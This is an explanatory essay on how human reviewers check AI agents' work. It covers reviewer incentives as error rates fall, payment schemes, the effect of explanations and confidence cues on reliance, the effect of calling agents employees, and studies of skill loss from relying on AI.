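Checking takes time, so a reviewer who knows exactly how reliable an agent is may still have good reason not to check its work. Suppose a check takes her 10 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each error she misses costs her 200 minutes later. Checking pays when the agent's error rate $e$ satisfies

$$0.8 \times 200 \times e > 10, \quad\text{which means}\quad e > 6.25\%$$

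Suppose an agent is wrong on 10% of tasks and a person checks its work, leaving undetected errors in 2% of tasks. If a new model halves the agent's error rate to 5% and the person therefore stops checking, 5% of tasks end with an undetected error, more than twice as many as before.

It makes sense for her to stop checking, because her average time per task falls from 14 minutes to 10, and it would be 12 if she kept checking. Her choice becomes a problem when errors also take up other people's time. In the last column below, each undetected error takes another 400 minutes of customers' time.

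| Agent's error rate | Does she check? | Undetected errors | Her cost per task | Cost including customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 2% | 14 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 5% | No | 5% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5% | Yes, because a rule requires it | 1% | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 2% | No | 2% | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

If we count the effects on everyone, not just the reviewer, checking is worthwhile when the agent's error rate is above about 2%. Between 2% and 6.25%, the reviewer saves time by not checking, but more errors reach customers than with the worse agent.

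The sudden jump occurs because the reviewer in this example makes either a full check or none. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can choose any amount of effort, and each extra bit of checking finds fewer errors than the last. With the same numbers, suppose a check of $s$ minutes catches a share $1 - 5^{-s/10}$ of errors, which is 80% after ten minutes. The reviewer should then check for 7.3 minutes if the error rate is 10%, and for 3.0 minutes if it is 5%. In both cases, about 3.1% of tasks end with an undetected error. A better agent saves her time, but it makes the results more reliable only once its error rate falls below 3.1%.

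A coordinator has to account for this reaction when assigning tasks. *Who Should Do What?* (2025) models a coordinator who sends each task to the AI, to a person, or to the AI with a person reviewing its work. The person adjusts her effort to the AI's accuracy. The paper looks for a generalized Nash equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its own choice and each side's choices can limit the other's options. In the example above, review at first leaves an undetected error in only 2% of tasks, so a coordinator might keep sending tasks to review after the agent improves, even though the reviewer has stopped checking and no longer catches anything. The paper's results are mathematical and numerical, so they don't show how closely real reviewers behave this way.

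Paying reviewers for right results is an expensive way to get them to check an agent's work. Suppose a reviewer's only stake in a result is a bonus if it is right, and checking raises the chance of a right result by 80% of the agent's error rate. To make ten minutes of checking worthwhile, the bonus has to equal 125 minutes' pay at a 10% error rate, 250 minutes' pay at 5%, and 1,250 minutes' pay at 1%. The reviewer would also collect it on nearly every task, because the agent is nearly always right. In general, the payment needed rises without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) credits this result to Bastani and Cachon (2025), who call it the human-AI contracting paradox.

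The paper proves that a payment scheme can avoid this by depending on more than observed accuracy. For instance, a company could plant known faults in 5% of tasks and pay 250 minutes' wages for each one a reviewer finds. Full checks would find planted faults in 4% of all tasks, so the bonus would average ten minutes' pay per task, however accurate the agent became. But someone has to make realistic faults and remove the ones reviewers miss.

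The reviewer also has to know the error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies what happens when workers misjudge AI's capability and adjust their effort accordingly. In the example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is 5% when it is 10% stops checking and loses six minutes per task, while one who believes it is 10% when it is 5% loses only two. With these numbers, too much trust does more harm than too little, even before counting the harm to customers.

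### Explanations

Explanations, a popular remedy for poor reliance on AI, often persuade people to accept advice without helping them judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received AI advice with or without an explanation in words. The advice was either a single recommendation or broken down by the kind of input behind it. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points for single recommendations and by 3.8 points for advice broken down by input.

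The gain didn't come from better detection of errors. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. That difference could be due to chance, and the interval around it allows for an override rate with explanations anywhere from roughly 32% to 44%. Explanations made people follow the advice somewhat more, and this effect didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Breaking the advice into parts did measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice.

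Following advice more often can improve results even if the person's judgement doesn't improve. In the example of 100 tasks, suppose the person follows the agent ten percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Then $r_{AI}$ rises to 80% and $r_{self}$ falls to 30%. The team gets 79 right instead of 78, but the person catches fewer of the agent's mistakes. If the agent's mistakes are much more harmful than hers, the extra right answer doesn't make up for the added harm.

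*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), an older experiment, found a clearer version of this trade-off. Explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice than explanations that only listed the features behind it. But the explanations with examples also lowered self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's decisions with and without explanations, as one would expect if the gains and losses often cancel out.

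*Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from evidence that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them. It tests showing a supporting explanation only when a person's trust is low, on the hypothesis that this reduces under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. Such a system has to detect low trust first, and the person may have good reason to distrust the agent.

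### Stated confidence, first answers and feedback

An agent can also state how sure it is. *Does More Advice Help?* notes that a simple confidence indicator may help people calibrate their reliance, but this depends on whether the agent is less sure when it is wrong. Suppose that in the 100-task example, the agent marks as doubtful 70% of the cases where only the person is right and 20% of those where only the agent is right. If the person keeps her own answer on the marked tasks and takes the agent's on the rest, the team gets 83 right, three more than the agent alone. If the agent instead marks 35% of each group at random, the team averages 76.5 right and would do better to ignore the marks and always use the agent's answer.

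Neither GPT-5-mini's confidence nor that of the trivia agents in *AI, Take the Wheel* was a good guide to how much to trust them. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reviews earlier studies that found people put in less effort when an AI's prediction is confident. This makes them less likely to check a confident mistake carefully.

Requiring people to answer before they see the agent's work keeps the agent's answer from influencing their first one, but it may encourage them to defend that first answer. In the hotel-review experiment, where everybody answered first, people who got no explanations switched to correct advice less than a third of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the advice before answering, so it can't show whether answering first caused this under-reliance.

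Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes more work on some tasks than on others. A moderator can decide in seconds whether to keep a post, then look at the software's recommendation. A developer who has to fix a bug herself before reading the agent's fix has saved no work. She could instead write down one decision first, such as whether the export should keep apostrophes, and compare it with what the agent did.

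Feedback on an agent's past accuracy could correct a reviewer who is wrong about its error rate, but she learns slowly from her own experience when errors are rare. If the agent makes errors on 5% of tasks, a reviewer who notices every error still has a 36% chance of seeing none in 20 tasks. With a 10% error rate, the chance is still 12%. A shared record of the team's results would give her a better estimate much sooner.

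If she knows only that the agent gets 80% right overall and she gets 70%, she should follow the agent whenever they disagree. The team then gets 80 tasks right instead of 78, but she no longer contributes. To get beyond 80, she needs to know which kinds of task the agent fails on. Feedback didn't clearly help the people labelling photographs, but the trivia teams, who got to know particular agents, became better at choosing between them.

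### Paying for attention where it helps

If the main problem is lack of effort, a bonus may work better than information. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared a bonus that applied to every decision with one that applied only where people were likely to do better than the AI. On decisions where people outperformed the AI, the targeted bonus raised average accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, while the uniform bonus lowered it slightly, to 48.2%.

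Both bonuses also slightly lowered accuracy on decisions where people and AI were equally good, and the researchers suggest that people deliberated unnecessarily. The targeted bonus improved results only on the decisions it covered. To use it, a company has to know in advance which decisions people make better than the AI, which is the same problem as deciding what to give to the agent. A company that knows this might instead send those tasks to people without showing them the AI's answer.

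### Calling agents employees

A reviewer's effort may also depend on who she thinks did the work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

The researchers then gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they told managers about who wrote them. One group read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and another that a human employee called Alex had. Both employees reported directly to the manager.

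Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the label had no statistically significant average effect on any main outcome. Differences appeared among managers whose own organisations already had agents on the chart. Compared with the AI tool label, the AI employee label changed their behaviour as follows:

| Outcome | With the AI tool label | Change with the AI employee label |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | down 0.07, or 16% |
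| Asked for another reviewer when asking could cost them | 50% | up 22 points, or 44% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | up 8 points |

F1 combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of her flags that marked real errors. Of every 100 errors, managers in this subgroup found about seven fewer when they believed an AI employee had made them. The human employee label produced no comparable drop.

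In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles explains the effect with the example of a spreadsheet. Someone who makes an error in a spreadsheet blames herself, but if she starts calling the spreadsheet Steve, she may come to think Steve made the error. Wiles also describes managers who ask for another reviewer as "kicking it down the road".

The paper's figures support a more favorable interpretation of those requests. Managers earned money for asking when they had found fewer than half of the errors, and lost money for asking when they had found most of them. Managers in the subgroup made the right choice about whether to ask about 17 percentage points more often under the AI employee label than under the tool label. They had reviewed less well, but many of them seem to have known it. In a real company, an extra reviewer might catch what they missed, but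 that would take more of somebody else's time.

The subgroup result is weaker evidence than the size of the full experiment suggests. If 23% of the 813 managers had agents on the chart, the subgroup contained about 190 people split across three conditions, and only 713 of the 813 submitted reviews that could count towards accuracy. The researchers assigned the labels at random but didn't randomly assign managers to organisations, and managers with agents on the chart more often worked for large companies and used AI more. Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they split the sample by company size, industry or AI use, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule out others.

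The result is relevant to the disagreement between Linear, which keeps a human assignee on every issue, and Atlassian, which puts agents in the assignee field. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. The experiment didn't test this recommendation, and naming an owner won't make that person check more carefully unless they have the time.

### Losing skills, or never gaining them

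The case for having people do some of the agent's tasks to stay in practice depends on whether relying on agents erodes skills or keeps newcomers from gaining them.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. They compared only examinations performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

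The drop of six percentage points is worrying because the doctors were experienced and doing their ordinary work. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that didn't use AI. The patients may have differed, the doctors' workload may have changed, and the examinations done without AI may have become less typical. Even if the AI caused the drop, the figures don't distinguish lost skill from reduced attention when doctors worked without it. The study is a good reason to test for skill loss, but it doesn't establish how much AI causes.

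In a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everybody then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the total (the paper gives 17%). Their average time wasn't significantly shorter, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and everybody with AI finished it. The largest difference was on questions about debugging. People without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them more. Developers also need debugging skills to review an agent's fix.

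Because Shen and Tamkin assigned access to the assistant at random, they can attribute the lower average score to it. The quiz came directly after the tasks, so it measured learning over about an hour. It doesn't show whether the difference lasts or whether experienced people lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, but they expect agents that need fewer instructions to have a larger effect.

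They also watched recordings of how people had used the assistant and found six patterns:

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
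| Began with questions, then let the AI take over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People chose these patterns themselves, and the groups are tiny, so the results don't establish that developers should ask more questions and delegate less. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. An experiment would have to assign the patterns at random to show that they cause the difference.

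*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, and then without it again. People who had requested help did worse in the last phase, and they requested it more often when it cost them less. They may have done worse because they were already struggling, although researchers can partly account for this using the initial test.

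*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those the researchers could link to teams in two elite contests. The researchers suggest that contests that ban AI select for people who use it to support their practice, not replace it. The study covers years instead of an hour, but the researchers inferred AI use from users' records rather than assigning it.

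These studies measure different things, so their results can't simply be combined. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning but cover few people for a short time, while records of AI use cover many people but don't show what they can do alone. It doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale. Issue trackers have the same limitation as usage records, since they show that a developer merged a fix but not whether she could have written it herself.

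How much practice people need depends heavily on what they learn from checking. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's error rate, $\varphi$ is how much skill a person gains from dealing with its errors, and $\gamma$ is how fast skill fades without practice. If $\varphi$ is twice $\gamma$, the share is 83% at a 10% error rate and 91% at 5%. People have fewer errors to learn from when the AI is more reliable, so they need more practice of other kinds.

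The formula assumes that people learn nothing from checking correct work. If they learn half as much from checking a correct result as from dealing with an error, the share falls to about 49% at a 5% error rate. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the participants who had the AI write code and then asked questions about it scored highest on the quiz, which suggests that people can learn from correct work if they examine it actively. But only two participants worked this way, and a reviewer who approves a fix without reading it learns nothing from it.
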